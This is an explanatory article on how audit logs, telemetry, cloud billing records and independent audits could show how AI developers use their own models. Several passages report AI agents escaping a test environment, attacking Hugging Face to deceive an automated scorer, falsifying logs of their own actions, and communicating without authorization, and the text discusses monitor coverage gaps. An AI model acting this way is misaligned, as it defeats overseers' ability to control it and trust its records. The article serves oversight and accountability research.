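# Audit Trails and Compute Telemetry as Evidence of How AI Developers Use Their Own Models

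## What internal use of an AI model is and what records it leaves

An audit trail is a set of records from which someone can later work out who did what on a computer system. Compute telemetry is a continuous record of measurements from running hardware, such as power draw, utilization (how busy a chip is), memory use and network traffic. Companies that develop large AI models collect a lot of both, mostly for security, billing and maintenance. The same records might also help regulators and auditors learn how developers use their own models. Developers use their most capable models in their own work, often before releasing them to the public and sometimes without releasing them at all, and outsiders have few other sources of evidence about this use.

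### Training, inference and internal use

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to calculate output. Training is computation that changes the weights. In its longest stage, the developer's machines repeatedly feed the model text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, without changing the weights. Models read and write in tokens, which average about four characters of English, so a token count is the natural measure of how much inference someone has used.

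The line between training and inference is slightly blurred. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Generating the attempts is the same calculation as inference, but the whole process counts as training because it changes the model's weights. A finished model that writes practice material for its successor is doing inference, however much a later training run depends on that material.

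Internal use means that a developer runs its own model for its own purposes, such as writing code, doing research or generating training data. A customer's chat with the same model is not internal use, even if it runs on the same chips.

Researchers disagree about how to define internal deployment. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on the subject, defined it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) used nearly the same definition. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects the word "exclusively". It defines an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks" inside the company, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational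 infrastructure. These tasks include machine learning engineering, training data generation, model evaluations, safety research and the maintenance of core systems. A model sold to the public counts if the developer uses it for such tasks. The paper calls models that only the developer can access "unreleased models", and acknowledges that they carry a danger of their own, since outsiders who have never tried a model can hardly judge what a thief could do with it.

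The choice of definition affects what a log has to contain. If a deployment counts as internal only when the model is unreleased, an auditor with a list of released models could identify internal deployments from version names alone. Under the definition that Charnock and colleagues prefer, version names are not enough, because the same model may help a customer with a recipe and rewrite training code. The auditor has to learn what the task was, which is much harder to get from a record. This definition still seems better for this purpose, because an agent with write access to a training codebase raises the same concern whether or not the public can buy the model behind it.

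### What developers use their own models for

So far, AI developers use their own models mostly to write code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* puts Google's share at 25 percent in October 2024 and reports that human developers review what the models generate. These measures are crude because they count a routine line of code the same as an important one.

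OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Most of this goes to agents, which are models that work through software tools for long stretches with little supervision. For every workday of human labour, the research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labour. In January, the agents' tokens went mainly to research and infrastructure code. That category has since grown, as have technical help and the monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning remains a very small share.

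By November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) was reporting that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and that the heaviest users ran up costs of $23,000 a day. The same agents failed three quarters of complex coding tasks on inference software. Internal use also extends well beyond research. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the average lawyer or recruiter at the company now produces more than 85 percent of their output tokens with Codex, its coding agent. Drafting a contract this way is internal use in the broad sense, but it is hardly a privileged task.

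### Why outsiders want to check

When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Internal use produces no such signals, as Kwon and Casper point out, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to tell them. The internal version may also be riskier. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs.

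Apollo Research worried mainly about two outcomes: AI systems escaping human control while they automate AI research, and a small group gaining great power without the public knowing. Charnock and colleagues add more specific harms, including a misaligned or compromised model that manipulates safety research or poisons its successors' training data. The concern stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

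Outsiders get some access by agreement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator, test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR disclosed that any company could have left silently partway through and that participants could redact information about themselves. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations would begin assessments inside the company.

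Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't easily verify a developer's written report on its internal use. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published statement stays on file and a regulator can hold the company to it if it later proves false. This argument assumes that someone will be able to discover the falsehood. A whistleblower or an accident can expose a false statement about past internal use, but otherwise exposing it requires records.

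### The trail of one overnight task

Suppose that before going home, an engineer at an AI developer tells an agent to find out why the company's training code has slowed down since last week and fix it by morning.

When an employee logs in, the developer's identity system checks her credentials and records the account, device and time. The developer holds this record, and if it buys its login service from another firm, that firm probably has a copy. An auditor could use the record to learn who was at work, but it contains no information about any model.

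Next, before the agent can start, an access-control service checks whether her account may use this version of the model and open this codebase. The result goes into the access log, which the developer holds and which records which person or program used a model or its weights, when, and with what permission. An auditor could use this log to see who was allowed to access an unreleased model.

The agent then needs somewhere to run code, and perhaps chips to test its repair on. A job scheduler assigns the cluster's machines and records the account, the number and type of machines, the start and end times, and usually a project label. An auditor can use these records to learn how much hardware the job occupied. If the developer rents the hardware, the cloud provider has records too, but they may show only that the developer held a large block of machines all month, not which jobs ran on them.

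The model is already running on a model server, which keeps the weights loaded on a group of accelerators (chips built for this kind of arithmetic) and takes requests from many users at once. The agent may send it hundreds of requests overnight. For each request, the server can write an inference-job record with the model version, requester, time, hardware and number of tokens. These records are the best evidence of which model ran and how much, but weaker evidence of who ran it. The "requester" may be a service account that many agents share, and a request can be traced to the engineer only if the agent's software passes along an identifier for her session. Agents also start subagents, which adds steps between the engineer and the request.

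Some of the model's output consists of tool calls, which are instructions to read a file, edit it or run a test. The agent's software can log each call with its result, and the code repository separately records every change and its author. These are the first records that show the purpose of the night's work, because an auditor could see from them that the agent altered the code that will train the next model. The tool-call log is also the most sensitive record in the trail because it contains the agent's actions themselves, while the earlier entries are metadata. If one of the agent's tests launches a small training run, the inference task has produced a training job with its own scheduler record.

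Below the software, the only records are telemetry. Counters on each accelerator report utilization, memory use and power, often every few seconds, to whoever operates the machines. Because the server processes requests from many users together in one batch, nobody can divide a reading between the engineer's agent and the other users without the server's records. Power equipment in the rack, a cabinet that may hold dozens of accelerators, measures their combined draw for the building's operator, which may be the developer, a cloud company or a landlord. The electricity supplier bills the whole site, including cooling, from the facility meter. The supplier has no reason to favour the developer's account of events, but it cannot distinguish one overnight repair from the rest of the load.

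So the evidence gets more independent of the developer as it gets less informative about the task.

| Record | Who used the model? | Which model? | How much? | For what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login record | Yes | No | No | No |
| Access log | Yes | Yes, if it lists versions | No | At most a role or project |
| Scheduler record | The submitting account | Sometimes, from a label | Yes, in chips and hours | Only the label the submitter chose |
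| Inference-job record | Yes, unless agents share an account | Yes | Yes, in tokens | Rarely |
| Tool-call log | The agent's session | Sometimes | Number of actions | Yes, in detail |
| Accelerator counters | No | No | Yes, per chip | At most a hint of the type of computing |
| Rack power | No | No | Combined draw of the rack | No |
| Facility meter | No | No | Total for the site | No |

Coarse records can miss large changes in how a developer uses its compute. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to higher-security environments. In the following week, OpenAI reported, the share of its reinforcement learning hardware that went to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent, so the shift would be obvious in allocation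 records by model class but barely visible in records of the total.

Even a developer may not have complete records of how it uses its own models. OpenAI notes that its figures on coding agents cover "most, but not all, usage", because the tools its researchers rely on change quickly. An auditor who added up the same logs would miss the same usage.

### Why training is easier to notice

A large training run occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, usually at one site or a few. Each group of accelerators processes its own portion of the data, and then all of them exchange results and update the weights before any can continue. Because the chips calculate and pause together, the site's power draw can have a recognizable rhythm. Inside the company, the run appears in the scheduler as a single very large reservation, and dozens of people know it by name. A developer would find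 it hard to hide such a run from a cloud provider, and perhaps from a careful observer of the electricity supply.

Internal inference consists of many small requests. Each may last seconds or minutes and can run on any group of accelerators with a copy of the weights, without waiting for requests elsewhere. The developer also has good reason to run its own requests on the hardware and software that serve its customers, because idle chips are expensive and staff can use capacity that customers leave free at night. An engineer's request and a customer's may then be processed in the same batch, distinguished only by an account label. Total internal use can still be very large, as the 3.1 agent-workdays at OpenAI suggest, but if a developer doubled it, the change in machine activity would mostly look like growth in customer demand.

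### Checking afterwards and monitoring in real time

Real-time monitoring means that a developer watches its models while they work, so that someone can stop them. Checking afterwards means trying to establish what happened, and it is often done months later by somebody else. The July incident involved both. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal tool flagged unusual identity-related activity on July 19, about a week too late for real-time monitoring, and a day later the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

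The check afterwards went better. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, examined July 7 to 13 using data that included about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning. They established that the agents already had a way to produce answers to their test and had attacked to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Nobody could have learned this from measurements of power use. However, the reviewers depended on OpenAI for the transcripts and the choice of dates, and the agents had worked on falsifying the logs of their own actions.

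SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff. Monitoring has to be quick, and a faster version might check an action before the agent takes it. Since the security incident, OpenAI has extended monitoring to all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Wider monitoring gives an auditor more evidence only if the developer keeps the monitored sessions, because a monitor can work as intended even if the text is deleted the next day. A record for later checks can arrive slowly, but it has to be complete, unaltered and available when someone asks for it.

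## The case for developers logging their own use

Only the developer can produce a complete record of an agent's overnight task, from the engineer's login to the agent's last tool call. The most direct proposal for checking internal use is therefore that developers log all of it, keep the logs and have somebody examine them. This requires no new hardware and no help from cloud companies.

### Log now, read later

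Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues for logging internal use in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. After reviewing public materials, he worried that internal use was largely unmonitored, even though companies were relying on unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyze the results of safety tests. A model that helps write the code confining it could also weaken that code. Adler thinks an AI company is like a laboratory testing new pathogens, where a mistake inside the building can harm people outside it. A car company, by contrast, can drive a faulty prototype around its own campus without endangering pedestrians.

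At a minimum, Adler wants companies to log all internal use of their frontier models (their most capable ones), analyze the logs for signs of problems such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, and follow up on anything concerning. These are the steps that matter for evidence. Adler expects that companies will soon also need real-time controls that can interrupt a model, but those are for prevention.

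The best reason to log everything, and not just what looks suspicious, is that people often learn only much later what they should have been looking for. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had told its models they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. By searching about 481 million transcripts, the company found four cybersecurity evaluations in which this had happened. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed third-party systems in January, and Anthropic did not discover it until August. If the company had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, the transcript from January would have been gone by early March.

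Keeping transcripts costs more than keeping only alerts, but it preserves a record when the alerts fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's safety classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so anyone looking for misuse afterwards had to search the raw transcripts, which a developer that kept only flags would not have had.

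Reviewing internal use can also turn up problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that appeared when staff began limited use of a model trained for very long tasks. The company paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action. It later restored limited access (Tarre, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, 2026).

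Following up on what logs show matters as much as keeping them. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that an OpenAI team noticed unauthorized communication by the company's models in late May and that, by OpenAI's own account, nobody escalated its significance. The office also asks Anthropic about the network logs of its evaluation environments, so at least one legislator already expects developers to be able to account for such logs.

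### Turning logs into reports

Outsiders would mostly see reports that summarize developers' logs, since few people propose making the logs themselves public. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, give the most detailed template for what such reports should tell regulators about internal use. They point out that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

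The template covers two dangers, a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee or contractor who misuses one. For each, the developer has to address whether the model or person has the means to do serious harm, the motive to do it, and the opportunity to do it undetected. A system is in scope if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, for example because it is more capable or lacks safety filters. The developer would report every quarter, and within 14 days of a change or incident that undermines its earlier argument that the system is safe.

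Delaney and colleagues place logging under the opportunities available to insiders. The developer would state how it monitors access to internal models, whether it logs all interactions, and whether it searches the logs for unusual patterns. These answers would go in a confidential annex, since a malicious insider could use them to avoid detection. Delaney and colleagues also want developers to explain any category they leave out, because otherwise a regulator can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. But since this is a reporting standard, a developer that logs nothing could satisfy this item by saying so.

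Charnock and colleagues concentrate more on what the models are doing. Their list of disclosures includes the kinds of tasks, how long agents run without human steering, and the share of internal inference that goes to models doing privileged work. Interaction logging appears only as one example of a safety measure. Recognizing that the full list is long, they name four priorities:

- which concerning behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond
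- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones
- what safety measures apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

Under one proposal, developers would report on their internal use every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. They would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties.

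Neither proposal depends on a complete archive of transcripts, but a developer without good records could only guess at many of the figures.

| What the developer would report | Who proposes it | Where the figure would probably come from |
|---|---|---|
| Number of staff with access to models that have reduced safety filters | Delaney and colleagues | Access-control lists and access logs |
| Compute spent on experiments designed by AI models and by people | Delaney and colleagues | Scheduler records matched with the code repository |
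| Share of internal inference that goes to models doing privileged work | Charnock and colleagues | Inference-job records |
| How long agents work without human steering | Charnock and colleagues | Tool-call logs |
| Share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews | Charnock and colleagues | The code repository |

A regulator has some leverage over whether developers keep records, because a developer that reports a figure can expect a request for the records behind it.

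### What developers say they log today

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers which safeguards they required for broad internal deployment. One option was logging all inputs and outputs from internal use and keeping them for at least 30 days.

The Future of Life Institute's July edition has answers from three companies. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI ticked all five listed safeguards, including logging. xAI ticked only logging and said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployments, which leaves it unclear who was supposed to review its logs. OpenAI ticked no box and referred to its Preparedness Framework, under which it expects to add safeguards during development for models that reach or approach "Critical" capability.

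A later edition that year covered OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). OpenAI gave the same reply as before. Only one of the other answers that the Future of Life Institute published included logging, so at least one of the two companies that had ticked it in July did not tick it again. Another company selected misuse filters and restrictions on helpful-only models, but not logging. One chose no option and wrote that its safeguards depended on the product, the classifier, the type of harm and the use. The answers are self-reported, and a company that didn't tick the box may still keep logs, but they hardly suggest that logging is an industry norm.

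The companies have said more in 2026, mostly about monitoring. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 has sections on automatic offline (after-the-fact) monitoring of employees' use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and on monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). In April Anthropic still hoped to "improve the coverage of internal monitoring", so the coverage evidently had gaps. By August, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that covered the company's latest risk report, Anthropic was moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, with the stated aim of detecting misuse spread over many requests.

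In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was expanding its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It later extended monitoring to all internal uses that involve tools, the broadest coverage any developer has announced so far. However, EconoTimes reports only that OpenAI monitors "most" internal use overall, so monitoring may miss an employee who simply asks an unreleased model for advice.

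Google DeepMind has disclosed much less. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, wrote in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that it knew of no company except Anthropic and OpenAI that had published anything about its offline monitoring. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are made-up transcripts of a model doing something harmful. GovAI finds that their published results don't let outsiders judge how well the monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these transcripts, but later filters may discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

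GovAI recommends that companies publish, among other things, the share of outputs they monitor and the time between an attack and its detection. The list does not include how long companies keep transcripts, but it should if the transcripts are to be used as evidence.

### What it would cost to keep everything

Suppose a developer uses a trillion tokens a day internally. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that is $5 million of inference a day, about as much as 8,000 researchers would use at OpenAI's median rate per researcher in August.

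Storing the text is cheap. At four bytes per token, a trillion tokens take up 4 terabytes, so a trillion tokens a day add up to about 1,500 terabytes a year. Large cloud companies have in recent years charged roughly $20 per terabyte per month for ordinary storage, and about $1 for archives from which data may take hours to retrieve. At those rates, storing a year's text costs around $350,000 a year, or less than $20,000 in an archive.

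The real logs would be larger, because an agent's tools often produce far more output than the model reads, such as the complete results of a long series of tests. Images take up even more space. A screenshot that the model reads as about a thousand tokens can be a one-megabyte file, hundreds of times the size of the same number of tokens of text. Backups multiply the total. But text compresses well, and since agents typically resend the whole conversation with each request, a sensible log would store only what is new.

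On a pessimistic guess, tool outputs and images make the logs ten times larger and the company keeps three copies. A year of logs would then fill about 44 petabytes and cost $10.5 million a year to hold in ordinary storage. The inference that produced them would be worth about $1.8 billion, so storage would add around 0.6 percent, or about 3 percent if the company kept five years of logs. These prices are assumptions, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for storage costs to be a good reason not to log.

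Reading the logs takes much more computing than storing them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for OpenAI's safety monitoring at 20 percent during development. A developer could reduce this by reading only a sample at first and keeping the rest in case a question comes up, which makes storage especially useful. The more serious objection to a complete archive is confidentiality, since the archive would hold the company's code and research ideas in one place.

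### Who would read the logs

No team of people can read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so AI monitors have to do most of the reading. People decide what the monitors should look for, examine what they flag, and check that the logs cover what the company says they cover. Staff who run the models are poorly placed to check the logs' coverage, because they would be checking themselves.

One solution is internal audit, a department that examines a company's controls and reports directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the models, of the systems around them and of the company's governance. Logging falls under the systems audits, where an auditor would test on live systems whether the logs capture the relevant interactions and whether access controls work for unreleased models.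 Ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills needed, and the results stay valid longer than those of model tests because logging systems change more slowly than models.

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team of a chief audit executive inside the company and specialists from outside. The company could then give different people different levels of access, or let outsiders inspect sensitive records only in a controlled room. This might satisfy a board, but it does less for the public because the auditors report their findings to the company that employs them.

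Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent auditors with secure access to non-public information, including compute allocation, governance records and interviews with staff. Adler is one of the paper's many authors. The audits would explicitly cover internal deployment, and leading developers have since promised the White House to hire outside auditors of some kind. The paper grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence they justify:

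- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

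Auditors who read a developer's logs in the next few years will therefore have to partly trust that the logs are complete and unaltered. An audit can still catch carelessness, such as a tool that nobody connected to the logging system or a monitor that stopped running. Judging by the incidents known so far, carelessness is common.

Some outside reviewers already get limited access to developers' internal monitoring. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined a chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company supplied an internal review of the report and some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. Seeing selected results gave METR much less access than choosing its own sample from the logs would have. Charnock and colleagues describe a more demanding exercise, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks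 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Auditors disagree about how useful records are. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. AI search has weakened his point about documents, as Anthropic's scan of its transcripts shows. His point about people still seems right, because an auditor may need an engineer to explain what a project label meant. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research lab Transluce, doubts the value of sampling random interactions because it doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. That is a good objection to relying on logs for prevention,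 but a weaker objection to keeping them as evidence.

### Who decides what auditors publish

Outsiders gain little from an audit if the developer controls what the auditor may say. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving them the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They had discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

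The two sources said this position lasted until at least October 5, and one added that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on by October 8 (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all its work with reviewers, and that those it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. Until a new firm is familiar with its models, Anthropic reserves the right to check that firm's reports and sign off on them. OpenAI denied seeking sign-off on a report as a whole. It said that it normally takes out confidential details, and that reviewers are free to disclose any large cuts.

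These replies narrow the dispute but don't settle it. Anthropic's exception applies to newcomers, whose independence outsiders have had the least chance to judge. OpenAI's rule is better in one respect, because readers learn that something substantial is missing. Amodei had also said that Anthropic could redact proprietary or security-sensitive material but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor interviewed by Krywko, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

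An audit of logs may be easier to publish than an audit of a model. Readers mainly need to know what share of internal use the logs covered, how far back they went, whether the auditor chose the sample, and whether the company refused any request. An auditor can state all of this without quoting a prompt, and the contract could guarantee the right to do so. Some findings will remain contentious because what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. The share of compute going to automated research is one example. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues suggest a redacted report for the public and a full one for the board and sometimes a regulator.

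A good contract doesn't help if the developer can decline to sign one. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would not get access to new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

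## The case for cloud providers keeping the records

When a developer rents its hardware, the cloud provider keeps its own records of those machines, mainly to bill correctly, and the developer can't edit them. These records are much cruder than the developer's logs, but an auditor who suspects that a log is incomplete could compare it with what the developer paid for.

### Providers as go-betweens

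*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for using providers this way. It proposes that compute providers, the companies that own and operate large data centres, act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do when they check customers and report suspicious payments. Few companies can supply enough chips for the most advanced AI, and each usually serves several developers, so a regulator would deal with only a handful of firms.

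Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers. As securers, providers would help protect model weights from theft. As record keepers, they would store data on each customer's use of hardware and release it when the law required, for instance after an accident. As verifiers, they would check a customer's account of its work against data from the machines. As enforcers, they could cut off a customer that broke the rules.

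Record keeping matters most for checking past internal use, and it is also the easiest job for cloud providers because they already collect most of the data. Verification takes more effort. If a developer declared that a cluster would serve customers, for example, the provider would have to check whether the cluster's power use and network traffic fit that description.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) had already proposed a narrower set of duties, also borrowed from banking. Before renting out a very large amount of computing, a provider would establish who owns and runs the customer and ask in general terms what the computing is for. It would then watch for use that didn't fit the answer, and keep records of what it supplied or refused. The rules would start at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4,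 so they would affect only a few customers. Egan and Heim partly wanted to close a gap in US export controls, since Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips could still rent them.

Know-your-customer checks do little by themselves to reveal internal use, because providers already know who developers such as OpenAI are. A statement of purpose would help more, but Egan and Heim concede that providers would struggle to verify it, because training and large-scale inference both take a lot of computing. Their proposal does not address inference either. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, thinks the argument for using providers as intermediaries also applies to inference, but that nobody has worked out how this would operate in practice. Training customers are few and commit to long jobs, whereas inference consists of many small requests, often from software. With internal use,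 the provider at least knows the customer, but it usually sees the rented machines and not the requests running on them.

Neither proposal has become law in the United States. Heim and colleagues built theirs around President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The Commerce Department drafted know-your-customer rules, but only for foreign customers, and does not appear to have finalized them.

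### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to find out what they record. The researchers also considered how easily a customer could distort each kind of data.

| Kind of record | Examples | Do providers have it? | Could the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Company name, payment details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Often, by giving false details |
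| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Probably, but the work would become less efficient |
| Chip | Utilization, memory traffic | Some do | Probably, but the work would become less efficient |
| Content | Code, data, model | No | Does not apply |

The account record normally lists the company, because the company is the customer. It lists individual engineers only if the company gives its staff separate logins to the provider's systems.

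Providers also measure how much data enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. This could give a faint hint of internal use, because customers' chats have to cross the boundary, while an agent that edits code stored in the same data centre may send almost nothing across it. But text takes up so little space that other traffic can easily hide the difference.

How much a provider can observe depends partly on what it rents out. Some providers run management software beneath the customer's programs and can use it to take readings of each machine. Others rent out "bare metal", meaning whole servers on which the customer installs all the software. A bare-metal provider still controls the network and can measure power, but it probably gets readings from inside the chips only if the customer shares them.

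Cloud providers normally don't see the prompts, which model produced the answers, or why anyone wanted them, because they promise not to look at customers' data unless they have permission, need to do so to keep the system working, or face a legal order. Heim and colleagues accept this limit and reject giving providers routine access to customers' code. They conclude that a provider can't currently verify details such as which model a customer deployed.

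Encrypting data in use further limits what a provider can see. Cloud customers have long encrypted stored data and data travelling over a network, but a chip ordinarily has to decrypt data to calculate with it. With confidential computing, which NVIDIA's H100 accelerator and many newer chips support, the chip does this inside a protected area that the provider's administrators can't read. The provider therefore can't hand over the readable data, even if a government orders it to. The provider still knows how many machines the customer has, for how long, and how much power they draw.

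The same hardware might eventually give outsiders more information. A protected chip can sign a statement about what it ran, so a developer could prove that it had carried out a particular safety test without revealing the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes deployments among the things such hardware might report, but lists resistance to tampering and protection of trade secrets as open problems. For now, a developer that adopts confidential computing mostly reduces what its cloud provider can tell outsiders.

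### Comparing a log with a bill

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 accelerators for a 30-day month, and the provider bills it for 7.2 million accelerator-hours. The developer gives an auditor its scheduler and inference-job records for the month, and the jobs add up to 5.4 million accelerator-hours. The missing 1.8 million accelerator-hours are enough to run 2,500 accelerators all month.

There may be an innocent explanation. Chips break, engineers hold machines in reserve, and large jobs take time to restart after a failure. The provider's power readings would help settle this, because an accelerator draws much more power when working than when idle. If the readings show that nearly all 10,000 accelerators were busy, the developer's records leave out a lot of work. If the jobs in the log instead add up to more hours than the provider billed, either the log is wrong or some jobs ran on hardware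 the auditor doesn't know about.

The bill also sets a ceiling on the total amount of computing. Heim and colleagues call this a theoretical estimate:

computing = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization

If each of the 10,000 accelerators can perform 10^15 operations a second, together they can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. At 40 percent utilization, they would perform about 10^25. The auditor can calculate this maximum without knowing anything about the models, because it doesn't depend on what the developer ran. Turning such totals into a full account of internal use is much harder, because the auditor has to know how much computing each kind of work needs.

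Dates and places are easier to check than totals. A developer might say it gave up a cluster in March, even though the provider billed it through May. It might say an unreleased model ran only at one high-security site, even though it was also paying for similar machines elsewhere. The second discrepancy wouldn't prove anything about the model, but the auditor would know which sites to ask about next.

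An auditor can't tell from a bill whether the labels in a log are right. If a developer records its own agents' work as customer traffic, the hours in the log will still match the bill. A shift from one model to another, like OpenAI's reallocation of hardware away from Astra-class models in August, may not appear on the bill either. A developer that has reserved machines for a year generally pays for them whether they are busy or idle. To check a claim that it had paused some work, an auditor would need the provider's power or utilization readings as well as the invoice.

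Providers may not keep these readings for long. Heim and colleagues report that providers set different retention periods for different kinds of data, depending on how sensitive the data is and on business and legal requirements. A provider has good reasons to keep invoices for years, but little reason to keep second-by-second power readings once its engineers have finished with them. A rule that relied on providers' records would therefore have to specify which telemetry they must keep.

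### Whether the provider is independent

A provider's records are valuable in large part because a separate company keeps them, but some of the largest developers act as their own provider. Google and Meta run much of their AI work in data centres they own, and xAI built its own large cluster in Memphis. Their data centre records may still help, because someone who wanted to hide a job would have to alter those as well as the research team's records. However, the same executives are in charge of both departments.

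OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and some of the cloud companies they rent from are also their investors. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 the ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon, which the US Federal Trade Commission was then investigating. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27 percent of it, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had by then invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google also owned a stake. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Later funding rounds will have changed the percentages, but by the end of 2025 the three largest American cloud companies each had a financial interest in at least one of these two developers.

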